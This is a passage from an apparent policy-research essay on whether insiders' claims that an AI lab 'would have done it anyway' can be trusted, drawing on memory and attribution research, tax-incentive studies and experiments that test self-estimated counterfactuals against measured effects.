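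Insiders may misremember their own opinions too. Nisbett and Wilson recount a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, who asked high-school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including the busing of children to integrate schools. A week or two later they put the students into discussion groups of three who agreed about busing, and added a fourth student whom they had secretly given arguments for the other side. He persuaded most of the students who had favored busing to oppose it.

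Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original answers, and reminded them that the researchers had those answers and would check. Students who had not been through a discussion recalled theirs accurately. Among those who had, the students who originally favored busing remembered opposing it, on average more strongly than the original opponents did. No student thought the discussion had changed his or her mind.

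The students were teenagers discussing one issue, and a professional who argued against a policy in writing may find that harder to forget. But suppose outside evaluators persuaded a skeptical executive to support capability thresholds in the summer of 2023. If he misremembered his earlier view as the students did, he would sincerely say he had always been in favor and would see no reason to mention the evaluators.

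### Imagining the company without the pressure

Even with a perfect memory, an insider would have to imagine events that never took place. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts judge the plausibility of historical "what ifs" by whether the scenarios fit or threaten their own view of how the world works.

AI insiders have theories of this kind. One former employee may believe that companies never accept a costly limit until a government threatens them, and another that large customers will always insist on safety. If an interviewer asks both about the same company in the same month, the first will find it easy to picture 2023 without a policy and the second will find it almost impossible, even though they may agree on every fact about the company. To learn about the company rather than their general views, the interviewer needs the particular facts each relies on, such as which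 customer insisted and when.

Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found that spelling out alternative scenarios makes people judge them more probable. For example, a manager might tell an interviewer that there was a 0.3 chance her company would have published a policy without the minister's request. The interviewer then asks her about each possible route separately. She gives 0.2 to a customer forcing the policy, 0.2 to the company following a rival's, and 0.15 to the company's own researchers pushing one through. If the routes don't overlap, her total is now 0.55, although she has learned nothing new about the company.

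It isn't obvious which of her estimates is better. The detailed question may have reminded her of a customer she had forgotten, or it may only have made unlikely possibilities easier to imagine. If the interviewer had instead asked her for all the ways the policy could have stalled, her estimate might have gone down. An interviewer who describes only one side in detail can unintentionally push the estimate up or down.

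When people imagine what would have happened without a program, they also tend to leave out obstacles. Peters and McRae, the critics of energy evaluation, describe building owners who want efficient heating or refrigeration but can't find anyone competent to compare the options or run the equipment. These owners sincerely intend to act, but without the program they couldn't have done so. An AI company's staff might likewise have wanted to test models for dangerous abilities in 2023 but had nobody who knew how. If an outside group designed the tests for them, a manager may later clearly remember wanting to test the models and forget that the company had no means of doing it alone.

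### Why a persuasive influence gets less credit

Peters and McRae have a more radical objection to asking people whether they would have acted anyway. They think the answers are less reliable when the influence was more effective, and they use two theories from social psychology to explain why.

Attribution theory concerns how people explain behavior, including their own. Peters and McRae argue that a person who takes an energy-saving action comes to see herself as someone who does that sort of thing. When an evaluator asks why she did it, she answers that she is that kind of person and would have done it without the program. To answer otherwise, she would have to say that she used to have a different outlook. The effect is stronger when the experience was good, because people tend to credit themselves for what went well and blame outside forces for what went badly.

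Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of acting against one's stated beliefs or intentions. A participant who says "I did this, but I never meant to, and only the program made me" feels some of this discomfort. She can't undo what she did, so she changes her memory of why she did it. Peters and McRae stress that this happens whenever she thinks back, whether or not an interviewer is listening.

They add that early programs offered a customer advice and a rebate, and she could easily name both. Later programs also trained architects, labeled products and worked with manufacturers, until the efficient choice became the normal one. By the time the customer decided, everyone around her was recommending it, and she had little reason to remember the decision. She would truthfully report that she needed no persuading, and the evaluator would score her as a free rider. The program would lose credit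 because it had changed what people regard as normal.

If this is right, a lab's staff would give little credit to a summit that convinced them frameworks are sensible, but plenty to a law they resented. Interviews would then make coercion look more effective than persuasion even if persuasion had achieved more. Advice from outside evaluators would be among the influences most likely to be overlooked, because staff who take good advice soon regard it as their own opinion.

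The argument is much stronger as a warning than as a measurement. Peters and McRae derive it from theory and do not compare customers' answers with what similar customers did without a program. Such comparisons are the proper test, and researchers have made them elsewhere. Goethals and Reckman's study supports the argument, because the students had clearly been persuaded and could not tell that they had been.

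Nisbett and Wilson's results partly suggest the opposite. If people name whatever cause sounds plausible, they should give too *much* credit to a famous summit or a controversial bill. Under both accounts, people should underrate quiet influences, which are neither memorable nor obvious. The accounts conflict when a prominent influence, such as a summit, acted on a company that now likes its policy. Insiders might then credit the summit because it is a plausible cause, or the company because they are proud of it. The psychology alone doesn't settle which effect is stronger, so an analyst who automatically discounts every claim that a safeguard would have happened anyway is going further than the evidence allows.

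Ridge and colleagues, evaluators who defend self-reports, replied to the critics that good design reduces these errors. California's guidelines for self-reports, for example, identify three types of bias and give detailed instructions for minimizing each, as Peters and McRae describe them. Peters and McRae answer that such guidelines address biases that arise between the respondent and the interviewer, such as a wish to please, whereas attribution and dissonance take effect before the interview begins.

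Both sides have a point, because the errors are of different kinds. A better question can stop a respondent from guessing, and Ericsson and Simon's evidence suggests that specific questions asked soon after the event get much better answers than general ones asked late. An evaluator who interviews people before or while they decide can record their opinions before they change. But once a person's memory has shifted, better wording does little to correct it. Goethals and Reckman warned students that their answers would be checked, yet the students still misremembered their own earlier opinions, as a comparison with their original questionnaires showed.

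Energy evaluators have not settled this question. In their guide, Violette and Rathbun say the definition of net savings is unsettled, and they prescribe no single method. They treat participant surveys as one option alongside randomized trials, sales data, expert judgment and tracing a decision's history.

### One decision seen from three positions

In the experiments above, people explained their own behavior. A lab employee has to explain a decision that other people helped make, and she can't learn their reasons by introspection.

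In a hypothetical case, a company published a framework in October 2023 after a minister asked for it. A researcher on the testing team had been developing tests for dangerous capabilities since the spring. In September her manager told her to finish by mid-October, and she took this for an ordinary internal deadline. As she sees it, the framework was well under way and nobody outside the company influenced it.

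The policy lead took the call when the minister's office made its request. She then saw a burst of activity and a published document, so she naturally concludes that the request produced the document. She may not know how far the tests had already come, or that the chief executive had promised a large customer a safety policy by the end of the year.

The chief executive's seniority makes him the best source on the final choice. He knew about the customer and about a product launch that was competing for the same people, and he can say what he weighed up and what the board discussed. But he may know less than anyone about where the options came from. He received the tests as a finished proposal, and may not know that his researchers had got the idea from an outside evaluator, or that two of them had threatened to resign if the company shelved the tests.

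All three can be right about their own part and still mislead an interviewer about whether the company would have published. Suppose that publishing by the end of November required finished tests, a text that the lawyers would accept and a place on the board's agenda. The researcher estimates a 0.9 chance that the tests would have been ready without the request, the policy lead estimates 0.8 for the text, and the chief executive estimates 0.5 for the agenda item. Each estimate is at least one half, but if the three events are independent, the chance that all of them would have happened is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.36, so the company probably would not have published by then.

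The assumption that the three steps are independent is itself a guess. If the same problems would have delayed all three, the combined chance could be as high as 0.5, and if the steps tended to go wrong on different occasions, it could be as low as 0.2. No single employee is well placed to know how the steps were related. An interviewer gets better evidence by asking each employee about the step he or she saw than by asking all three to guess only about the company as a whole.

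### What insiders can still report

Nisbett and Wilson listed private facts that a person knows better than any observer: events in her own past, what held her attention, her feelings and evaluations at the time, and her plans. Ericsson and Simon noticed that this is almost exactly what their own theory says people can report. So the two pairs of researchers agree fairly well on what to ask people for, and people can report most of it without speculating about what would have happened.

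An employee can say when she first saw a draft, who wrote it and whether it already had capability thresholds. She may get the month wrong, but the date can be checked against a file or an email. A budget line is better evidence than a remembered intention, because a company that paid for a testing team in June had begun to act on its plans, though it still might not have published anything.

Objections can be more informative than support because they show what stood in the way. Suppose the head of product argued in August that thresholds would delay the next model, and the proposal stalled. If he withdrew the objection in the week after the minister's request, the request may have been the reason. If he withdrew it in early September, before anyone had heard from the minister, there was some other reason. The interviewer should ask his colleagues or check the minutes as well as asking him,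 because he may now support the policy and have forgotten that he opposed it.

A detailed answer is also better evidence that an insider remembers what happened. Ericsson and Simon give the example of a researcher asking someone who has solved a puzzle whether she used subgoals, meaning intermediate targets. A plain "yes" proves little, because she could say it without remembering anything. If she immediately describes particular subgoals, and they fit the other evidence of how she solved the puzzle, it is hard to explain her answer unless she remembers them. Similarly, an insider could say "The summit focused minds" without remembering any particular event. The insider could hardly use a general theory of companies to come up with "The board moved the item from March to October on the day after the letter came", and other people can check that claim.

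Insiders are much less reliable when they divide credit among several influences, recall the odds they would have given beforehand, or report why a colleague changed his mind. Their failure to mention an influence is also weak evidence that it played no part. The psychologist Karl Duncker, quoted by Ericsson and Simon, observed that a person's report of her thinking is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". A manager who gives a full account of the framework but never mentions the minister may not have known about the request, may have forgotten it, or may have thought it too minor to bring up.

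## What lab staff, officials and advocates gain from each answer

Suppose a chief executive knows that his company would have published its safety policy without a minister's request. What he says about it may still depend on his audience. At a hearing on a bill that would make such policies compulsory, he can say "we would have done it anyway" to suggest that the bill is unnecessary. If investors ask why the next model is late, he may find it more comfortable to say "the government expected it of us." Neither remark is a lie, since the minister did ask and the company was willing.

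If a chief executive would tell legislators the same thing whether or not it was true, his saying it gives them no reason to believe it, though it may still be true. A researcher therefore needs to know which answer would have helped the speaker with that audience at that time.

### Which answer serves whom

Labs usually gain from saying that a safeguard would have happened anyway. This answer reassures customers and recruits that the company cares about safety, and it helps the company resist a law. It can also help a law pass, because a rule that every serious developer already follows costs those developers little. A lab that finds a safeguard expensive may prefer to say "we cannot do this alone", since a law would impose the same cost on its rivals.

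Officials and advocates usually gain from claiming influence. A minister wants a record of achievement, and a campaign group has to persuade donors that their money changed something. But an official who relies on companies' voluntary cooperation may let them take the credit, and so may an advocate who hopes to comment on the next draft. An advocate who wants a stronger law has another reason to play down her success, because legislators may see no need for the law if voluntary pledges worked.

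Former employees' interests are the hardest to predict. One who resigned after losing an argument about safety may prefer to say that the company acted only under pressure. Another who still owns shares gains if the company looks responsible. Confidentiality agreements may stop former employees from giving the details others would need to check either answer.

| Respondent | Answer that usually helps | Main audience | Why the other answer may help more |
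|---|---|---|---|
| Lab executive | "We would have done it anyway" | Customers, recruits, legislators | The company wants a law that binds its rivals, or an excuse for a delay |
| Lab safety researcher | "Our team was already doing it" | Managers, colleagues | Fear of regulators keeps managers interested in the team's work |
| Official | "It took our request" | Voters, superiors | The official needs the company's cooperation |
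| Advocate | "It took our campaign" | Donors, members | The advocate wants access to the lab, or wants to show that voluntary action fails |
| Former employee with a grievance | "They acted only under pressure" | Press, legislators | The employee wrote the policy and wants credit for it |
| Former employee with shares | "They would have done it anyway" | Investors, press | A law that binds rivals would raise the value of the shares |

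These entries are guesses from each person's position, and a particular interview may overturn any of them.

### Statements that cost the speaker something

A *statement against interest* is one that makes the speaker lose credit, money or standing, so the speaker is less likely to make it if it is false. Suppose a campaigner tells her donors, "The company had a finished draft before we ever called." She is giving up credit in front of the people who pay her, and she has little apparent reason to invent it. If she says the same thing to the company's policy team, whom she hopes to work with, she loses nothing and may flatter them.

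The researcher therefore has to work out case by case whether a statement helped or hurt the speaker. That depends on the speaker's job, who was listening, what decision was pending and whether the speaker expected the remark to become public. How much the statement hurt the speaker also matters. A minister who credits the company a month before an election gives up much more than a retired official, who loses only a little pride.

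A statement that goes against the speaker's interests is less likely to be slanted, but the speaker may still be mistaken. For example, a campaigner may believe the company had a finished draft when it had only an outline.

### Companies that gain from having needed a push

Business tax breaks are a good test of answers from people with a stake in them, because researchers have other ways of estimating the truth. A state that offers a company a tax break to build a factory there benefits only if the company would otherwise have built elsewhere. The company and the officials who arranged the tax break both gain from saying it was decisive. Jensen (2017), in *Exit Options in Firm-Government Negotiations*, recounts how South Carolina raised its offer to BMW from $35 million to $150 million after the company received a bid from Nebraska. BMW's internal documents show that Nebraska wasn't a contender.

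Jensen, a political scientist, studied a Texas program called Chapter 313, which let companies that made large investments pay school taxes on only part of the investments' value. A company with a $1 billion plant in San Antonio might pay tax on just the first $100 million. Each company had to explain why the tax break was a "determining factor" in its choice of location. Most of the explanations were vague, so Jensen looked for evidence in what the companies had paid.

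The local school district had to approve each tax break and could ask the company to hand back part of the saving. Texas eventually compensated the district for its lost revenue, so the district had little reason to refuse and a strong reason to bargain. Because state law fixed the size of the tax break and the district gained little from new jobs, the company's only real leverage was the threat to build elsewhere. Jensen reasoned that companies already committed to the site would hand back much more than companies with a believable threat. Across 257 projects from 2002 to 2014, companies handed back an average of 31% of the saving. About one in eight handed back less than 10%, and one in ten handed back more than 48%.

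To turn those payments into an estimate, Jensen needed some cases where he knew whether the company had needed the tax break. He relied on insiders for these. One was Lynn Moak, whose consultancy had advised school districts on more than half of the 35 agreements signed by 2007. "I can think of only four that really needed the incentives," Moak told a newspaper. Those four companies had handed back between zero and 7% of their savings. Jensen also showed the full list of projects to people who had lobbied for or against the program or worked in Texas economic development. Five of them gave 106 opinions, 82 of which were that the company had not needed the tax break. They disagreed with one another about 11 projects.

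Jensen fitted one statistical model to Moak's judgments and another to the opinions the experts agreed on. He then used each model to estimate the probability that each of the 257 companies had needed the tax break. The averages were between 10% and 13%. His headline finding is that only 15% of the companies would have invested in another state without the program, though most of his models produced lower estimates.

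This estimate relies on insiders more than it may seem to. Moak's four out of 35 is 11%, so the first model largely extends his count to the later projects. Texas also capped the payments from 2009, which made some later companies look more willing to leave than they were. Jensen therefore thinks his method overestimates how many companies the program attracted.

Moak's remark probably hurt his interests more than it helped them, but a reader who knew only that he worked in the industry couldn't have told. His firm earned fees from the program, and telling a newspaper that 31 of 35 deals had been unnecessary gave the program's critics a good argument. But he also bargained for the school districts, which could get larger payments from companies with nowhere else to go. Jensen knew of no district consultant who took a percentage of those payments, which makes that motive weaker. A reputation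 for spotting bluffs might also have brought Moak clients.

Some companies made similar admissions in writing. Jensen examined 86 applications from 2002 to 2008, before Texas began posting them publicly, because he thought companies had become aware of public scrutiny once it did. Dow Chemical disclosed in a footnote that it had started construction before applying. JD Wind submitted an application for a wind farm that had already been running for three years. In 29 of the 86 cases, Jensen found evidence in the applications, company announcements or construction records that the company would very probably have invested in Texas anyway.

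These admissions did the companies almost no harm, although they look like statements against interest. The school districts wanted their payments and approved the deals regardless.

### Checking the claims against thirty studies

Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 US studies of state and local incentives. He concluded that between 2% and 25% of the companies that receive a typical incentive would probably have decided differently without it.

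*Estimating the Influence of Incentives on Investment Decisions* (2020) explains that many of the studies behind these estimates compare job growth or other outcomes across companies or areas after the fact and infer the incentive's effect from the differences. Most of the estimates don't come from surveys, so Bartik's range is a fairly independent check on what companies and officials claim.

The studies have biases too. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives*, Bartik judged that most of the estimates were probably too high. Those estimates had a median of 23.5%, compared with 3.4% for the estimates with no obvious bias and 12.7% for all the estimates. So 25% is better read as an upper limit than as a best guess.

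Officials' own figures are far higher. Agencies that promote incentives tend to credit them with 100% of a project's benefits, according to *Estimating the Influence of Incentives on Investment Decisions*. The paper describes how two consultancies, Smart Incentives and the Center for Regional Economic Competitiveness, sought a more accurate estimate by scoring 41 projects for Michigan's economic development agency on seven factors. They estimated that for most projects the incentive was responsible for about 50–70% of the decision to invest.

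Half of the score depended on whether the company had credibly considered several locations and whether it had described a financing gap or a competitive disadvantage. Much of this information came from the company's application. The consultants acknowledged that their weights relied heavily on professional judgment, and argued that a discretionary grant like Michigan's may influence companies more than an ordinary tax break. But because companies earned points for describing a need, the scores would tend to show that they needed the money.

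Companies can be more candid than the agencies. *Job creation and firm-specific location incentives* (Jensen, 2016) surveyed companies that had received incentives in Kansas. They highly recommended the program to other firms, yet few said they had hired more people because of it, and very few said they would have left the state without it. Admitting this went against their interest in protecting a program they liked. Employment data also showed no detectable effect on their growth.

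Elsewhere the answers vary widely. In a World Bank survey in East Africa, 93% of respondents said their company would have invested anyway, according to the Center for Global Development. In the surveys listed in TEPAV's *Effectiveness of Tax Incentives in developing countries* (2010), the share of investment that did not depend on incentives was 78% in Mozambique but only 15% in Nicaragua. The survey answers alone don't show whether the Nicaraguan companies were bluffing or were exporters that really could have gone to a neighboring country.

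None of these percentages applies to AI safeguards. A tax break pays a company for something it may already want to do, while a minister who requests a safety policy asks the company to take on a burden. The incentives also tend to be reversed, since companies seeking a tax break gain from saying they needed it, and labs resisting a law gain from saying they would have acted without one. An analyst who learned from the tax studies to distrust claims of need, and did the same with AI labs, would correct many answers in the wrong direction.

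### When the job shapes the belief

Officials may come to believe the answer that suits them. Bauerle Danzman and Slaski (2021), in *Explaining deference*, surveyed 63 people at agencies that attract foreign investment. Each person saw eight pairs of imaginary sites and, in each pair, chose the one they thought more likely to attract an investor. The sites differed in their tax holidays, help with permits, training grants, introductions to local suppliers and distance from a port. People's choices showed how much weight they gave to tax holidays, though nobody asked them directly.

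Staff whose raises or promotions depended on closing deals favored sites with ten-year tax holidays, while other staff showed no statistically significant preference. Bauerle Danzman and Slaski found a similar pattern when they compared agencies with and without politically appointed directors. But the sample was small, and the groups generally did not differ significantly when compared directly. People who already believed in tax breaks may also have been drawn to jobs that rewarded deals.

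If the pattern is real, it is a problem for interviewers, because the respondents were choosing between imaginary sites and had no deal to defend. An official who has spent a year organizing a summit may likewise sincerely believe that it produced the policies companies announced there, and promising her anonymity will not change that belief.

### Shares that add up to more than 100%

People also tend to overestimate their own part in shared work. In 1979 the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked husbands and wives how much responsibility each had for activities such as making breakfast and cleaning the house. For most activities, the spouses' shares added up to more than 100%. They also claimed too much responsibility for causing arguments, so vanity can't be the whole explanation. Ross and Sicoly thought people remember their own contributions more easily than other people's.

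Juliana Schroeder, Eugene Caruso and Nicholas Epley reported in 2016 that over-claiming increases with group size. Many people may have contributed to a frontier safety framework, including researchers, lawyers, executives, outside evaluators and officials, so their claimed shares could add up to far more than 100% even if all of them tried to be fair.

Over-claiming pushes a lab researcher toward "we would have done it anyway" and a minister's adviser toward crediting the request.

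But an interviewer should not assume that people are exaggerating whenever their claims add up to more than 100%. Suppose a policy needed the researcher's tests, the minister's request and a customer's deadline, and would have failed without any one of them. All three people could truthfully say, "It would not have happened without me." Their claims would conflict only if they were shares of the credit, for example if each person claimed 60% of it.

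### What employees may leave out

AI company employees can lose more than credit by answering frankly. Outside reviewers can check whether a company follows its own safety framework, partly by interviewing staff. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn that employees may withhold or alter what they tell these reviewers, because some fear retaliation from managers or colleagues and others think that speaking up would change nothing.

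Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which people who shared a reward acted dishonestly as a group, and suggest that a model's release or a rise in the company's market value could be such a reward. Employees may also worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. If a review shows that a company knew of a possible harm and did not respond properly, someone could use the finding in court as evidence of negligence.

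Homewood and colleagues based these warnings on research in other settings and did not measure how often AI employees hold back. They also cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they haven't reported to senior managers, so employees can be more open with an outsider as well as more guarded.

Legal risk can discourage a company from saying it would have adopted a safeguard anyway, a claim it usually benefits from making. Suppose an employee wants to show that her company would have tested a model even if the minister hadn't requested it in September. Her best evidence is that the safety team had warned managers about the model in April. But the warning also shows that the company had known of a danger for five months without acting. If the model harmed someone in July, the company's lawyers would much rather she didn't mention the warning, even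 though it supports the company's claim that it needed no prompting.

### Anonymity when few people were in the room

To reduce self-censorship, Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews that staff can trust to be anonymous, and strong protection for whistleblowers. They also want managers to explain exactly what confidentiality agreements cover, since employees may stay silent about things they are free to discuss.

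Anonymity protects people best in a large group. If 400 employees answer a survey, a manager will struggle to work out who complained. But if seven directors attended the meeting that approved a policy, the remark "I opposed the thresholds until the minister wrote to us" will identify the speaker to the other six. The details that make an insider's account easiest to check often reveal who gave it. An interviewer can publish the general point and keep the details private, but readers then have to trust the interviewer's judgment.

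Officials were unwilling to take part in Bauerle Danzman and Slaski's survey if it recorded their country, because they feared their answers could reflect badly on their agency. The researchers dropped the question, so they could not check directly whether officials in richer and poorer countries answered differently. They used the number of employees at each agency as a rough substitute for national wealth.

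Anonymity also leaves other interests in place. A campaigner still wants her movement to get the credit, and a shareholder still wants the company's value to rise. Both can exaggerate more safely, because colleagues who would have contradicted them don't know who spoke. A former employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement anonymously has still broken it, and if only three people knew a fact, the company may guess who disclosed it. A cautious former employee will therefore leave that fact out, and the interviewer may never learn that it existed.

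## Counterfactual reports compared with experiments

Researchers can't check an insider's account of October 2023 by rerunning that month without the minister's request, but they can check similar accounts in other fields. If a program picks its participants at random from its applicants, the outcomes of the applicants it turned away show roughly what would have happened to the participants without it. Researchers can ask the participants what they think would have happened and compare their answers with those outcomes.

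Few studies have compared counterfactual reports with experiments. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox had looked for such studies for more than a decade when they wrote *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (2021), and they knew of only three besides their own.

### Comparing before with after

*Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2006) begins with an experiment in the main US job-training program for disadvantaged people in the 1980s and 1990s. The experiment covered 20,601 applicants at 16 local sites, of whom usually about two-thirds were admitted at random. About 18 months later, a yes-or-no survey question asked participants whether the program had helped them get a job or perform better at work.

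An experiment gives the average effect on a group, but the economists wanted to know whether each person's answer was right. They estimated individual effects in two ways. One was to compare admitted and rejected applicants within small subgroups of similar people. The other was to assume that the program didn't change how people ranked by earnings, so that someone at the 70th percentile of the admitted group would also have been at the 70th percentile without the program. Under both methods, people's answers had little relationship with the estimated effects, which suggests that evaluators could learn very little from a "yes" about whether the program had worked for that person. Because the answers were yes or no, the study doesn't measure the size of the errors in dollars.

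Participants were, however, more likely to say that the program had helped if they were earning more than before they entered it. The type of training they had received and how well they were doing in the labor market also predicted their answers. Smith and colleagues suggest that participants took mental shortcuts, such as treating the change since the program began as the program's effect, or assuming that an expensive service must have helped.

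The before-and-after shortcut is especially misleading here because many people qualified for the program because of low family income over the previous six months, and some of them would have recovered without training. Suppose a participant's earnings rose from $400 a month to $900, while the earnings of similar people whom the program rejected rose from $400 to $850. The participant sees a gain of $500, but the program contributed only $50 of it.

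There are two reasons not to judge the trainees too harshly. Estimates for individuals are much less certain than averages, and a participant may have known things about her own case that her subgroup's average didn't reflect. The question also left her to decide what "helped" meant, so she may have been judging the program by something other than earnings or employment. Even so, her answer is not a usable measure of the program's effect on earnings.

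In the 2021 book, Smith and colleagues repeated the comparison for two other labor-market programs. They again found essentially no relationship in one of them, the National Supported Work Demonstration. In the other, Connecticut's Jobs First, they found a modest positive relationship, mainly among older participants. They conjecture that a differently worded question may explain the better result.

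A before-and-after comparison can work well when nothing else has time to change. For *Treatment Effect Estimation Using Self-Estimated Counterfactuals Under Varying Conditions*, Mueller and Gaus (2018) recruited 800 people through a German website for 40 small trials. In each trial, ten people watched a seven-minute video about organ donation and ten did not. The viewers rated either their knowledge of the subject or their attitudes toward it from 0 to 6, and also estimated what their rating would have been if they had never seen the video. The ratings of the ten people who hadn't seen it served as the benchmark.

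Viewers estimated the video's effect well. In the 20 trials on knowledge, they rated themselves at 5.0 and thought they would have been at 4.0 without the video, averaging the published results. The comparison group, who hadn't watched it, averaged 3.7. The viewers' own estimates therefore put the effect at about 1.0 point, while the comparison with non-viewers put it at 1.3. In the 20 trials on attitudes, both methods gave an effect of about 0.3 points.

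Over all 40 trials, Mueller and Gaus found that the viewers' estimates were 0.12 standard deviations lower than the experimental ones. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.32 too low to 0.08 too high, so the difference could be due to chance. Neither the viewers' level of education nor the order of the questions made a detectable difference.

Mueller and Gaus acknowledge that the viewers may simply have remembered what they knew before the video. Remembering works well over seven minutes but poorly over 18 months. The benchmark was also people's ratings of themselves, so the trials don't show how well people can estimate what they would have done. In an earlier trial, from 2015, the same researchers got more accurate estimates for attitudes than for self-reported behavior, which they attributed to the many other influences on behavior.

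Many things influence an AI company's decision to publish a policy. Suppose a company had no safety policy in August 2023 and published one in October. In between, its models may have improved, a rival may have published a policy, and a customer may have started asking questions. An employee who says "We had nothing before the minister wrote to us" may be right. But if she concludes that the letter caused the whole change, she is making the same mistake as the trainee who credited the program with all $500.

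### Judging one's own case

*A Firm of One's Own* (Brudevold-Newman, Honorati and colleagues, 2017) compared two ways of asking the counterfactual question. The researchers ran an experiment with women aged 18 and 19 who applied from three of Nairobi's poorest neighborhoods. They randomly offered some applicants training, start-up capital and mentoring to run a small franchise business, others a $239 cash grant, and the rest nothing. Between 14 and 22 months after the programs, about 24% of the women offered nothing were running a business. The franchise program had raised that share by 11.9 percentage points and the cash grant by 12.9.

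The interviewers asked each woman in the two programs to imagine 100 women like herself who had applied but not been admitted, and to say how many now ran a business. They then asked the same question about 100 women who had been admitted. The difference between each woman's two answers was her estimate of the program's effect.

On average, these estimates were close to the experiment's. Women in the franchise program put its effect at 12.3 points, 0.4 points above the experimental estimate. Women who had received the grant put its effect at 10.6 points, 2.3 points below the experimental estimate. The match is partly luck, because the experimental estimates are uncertain. The reported p-values imply a margin of error of roughly seven to nine points either way.

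The interviewers also asked each woman how likely she would have been to run a business without the program. The women's estimates were badly wrong. The franchise group's answers implied that the program had discouraged women from running businesses. About 36% of that group were running one, so their average estimate must have been above 36%. In the comparison group, 24% were running one, which suggests that the franchise group's estimates were at least 12 points too high.

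Some simple algebra shows why one method worked better. Let g be the true share of women who would run a business without the program, and b the program's true effect. The women believe that these numbers are g′ and b′, and each adds an extra amount, a, when she thinks about herself. The two methods then give:

> Actual share in the program, minus women's answers about themselves = (g + b) − (g′ + a) = b + (g − g′) − a
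>
> Answers about 100 admitted women, minus answers about 100 others = (g′ + b′) − g′ = b′

The estimate based on women's own cases is wrong if they misjudge how common businesses are or overrate themselves. Asking about the two groups of 100 removes both problems, as long as a woman makes the same mistake about both groups. For example, women in the franchise program underestimated how many women in both groups had paid jobs, but their estimate of the program's effect on paid work was still accurate.

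A lab manager who says "We would have published it anyway" is judging her own company. If she overrates it as these women overrated themselves, she will give outside pressure too little credit. But business owners in Nigeria made the opposite mistake.

McKenzie (2018), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, surveyed people who had entered a national business plan competition. The organizers had randomly assigned $36 million in grants to roughly 720 winners, about $50,000 each. McKenzie (2015), in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, had followed the applicants for three years and found that winning led to more new firms, better survival, and higher profits, sales and employment. He could therefore compare what people believed about the effect of winning with the measured effect.

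McKenzie asked winners to imagine that they had lost and losers to imagine that they had won. Each then estimated the percentage chance that they would now be running a firm, and how many employees and how much in monthly sales it would have. The losers were reasonably accurate about their chance of running a firm. McKenzie warns that this may have been an easy question, because the true effect was close to its upper limit. If nearly everyone who gets $50,000 ends up running a firm, a loser can be accurate just by giving a chance close to 100%.

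The losers greatly overestimated how much a grant would have increased the size of their firms. The winners overestimated how much the grant had helped their firms grow and survive, so they must have been too pessimistic about how their firms would have done without it. The women in Nairobi, by contrast, underestimated the effect of their program.

The answers from Nairobi fit Peters and McRae's argument that a successful program gets too little credit, but those from Nigeria contradict it, so even the direction of the error can vary.

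The kind of help may explain the difference. In Nairobi, the women who received training overrated themselves more than the women who received cash. People soon think of a skill they were taught as their own, which is harder to do with a $50,000 grant from someone else. This is a guess based on two experiments that differed in many other ways, including country and grant size.

### Right on average, uninformative about each case

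Averages can be accurate even when the individual answers behind them are unreliable. In *A credible approach for measuring inframarginal participation in energy efficiency programs*, Boomhower and Davis (2014) estimated the share of free riders in a large residential energy program, meaning participants who would have adopted the technology without a subsidy. They did not rely on what customers said. Instead, they compared participation among households just above and just below the thresholds that determined the size of the subsidy. These households should be nearly identical except for the subsidy they were offered. Boomhower and Davis concluded that about half of the participants were free riders.

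Suppose an evaluator asked 1,000 of these participants whether they would have done it anyway, and each secretly flipped a coin to choose an answer. About 500 would say yes, so the evaluator would get the right share even though no single answer contained any information. To find out whether real interviews do better, someone would have to question participants in the same program and compare their answers with a benchmark like Boomhower and Davis's. None of the studies described above does this for an energy subsidy.

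In a test of this kind, the answers from McKenzie's business owners did not correctly rank groups of participants by how much they had gained from winning. The accurate averages from Nairobi don't show whether any particular woman understood her own case, and the women's direct answers about themselves suggest that many didn't.

US taxpayers did better in *Reported Effects versus Revealed-Preference Estimates* (Parker and Souleles, 2019), which studied the stimulus payments that the federal government sent to households in 2008. The payments went out in a nearly random way, so Parker and Souleles could estimate from households' behavior how much extra spending the money caused. Households' own reports of their response gave a similar average, and households that reported a larger response also had a larger measured one.

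However, economists disagree about how much people really spent. *Micro MPCs and Macro Counterfactuals* argues that estimates from household behavior are too high and hard to reconcile with spending in the economy as a whole. It mentions surveys by Sahm and colleagues that put the extra spending at around a third of each dollar, below the best-known estimate from behavior. If the paper is right, some households' reports may have been more accurate than the behavioral estimates. The agreement that Parker and Souleles found would also be less reassuring, since both methods could have given the same wrong answer.

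Anyone studying a particular company needs answers that are informative about that company. If outside pressure was decisive for the safety frameworks of six companies out of twelve, insiders could correctly estimate the share at half without being able to say which six.

### Correcting hypothetical answers with real choices

When answers are wrong in a consistent way, a researcher may be able to correct them. *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations* (Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues, 2021) proposes doing this for answers about imaginary choices. People usually overstate what they would pay, especially for options that seem virtuous, but their hypothetical and real choices still tend to be closely related.

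Suppose a researcher wants to know how price affects snack sales, but each snack has only ever had one price. The method has three steps:

1. Ask people whether they would buy each snack at 25 cents, and whether they would buy it at 75 cents.
2. Look up how many people really bought each snack at its actual price, and estimate how hypothetical answers translate into real purchases.
3. Use that relationship to predict real purchases at both prices, and subtract one prediction from the other.

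If H(1) and H(0) are the hypothetical answers with and without the influence, and β is the estimated rate at which answers turn into real choices, then in the simplest case:

> Estimated effect = β × (H(1) − H(0))

For example, 50% of people might say they would buy a snack at 25 cents and 30% at 75 cents. If people actually buy 60% as often as they say they would, the predicted shares are 30% and 18%. The lower price is then predicted to raise the share who buy by 12 percentage points, rather than the 20 implied by their answers. The full method can also use answers about motives, such as how tempting a snack is or how buying it would look to others.

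Bernheim and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory where some participants really bought snacks at both prices, so they knew the true effect. They then pretended to know sales at only one price per snack, and chose those prices so that a simple comparison would mislead. Their corrected estimates came close to the true effect.

Researchers also tried to correct the answers by changing the questions, for instance by urging people to take their choices seriously or asking what other people would choose. In the laboratory, these changes mostly added new errors without removing the original one. Asking about other people worked well in Nairobi, but it may not work everywhere.

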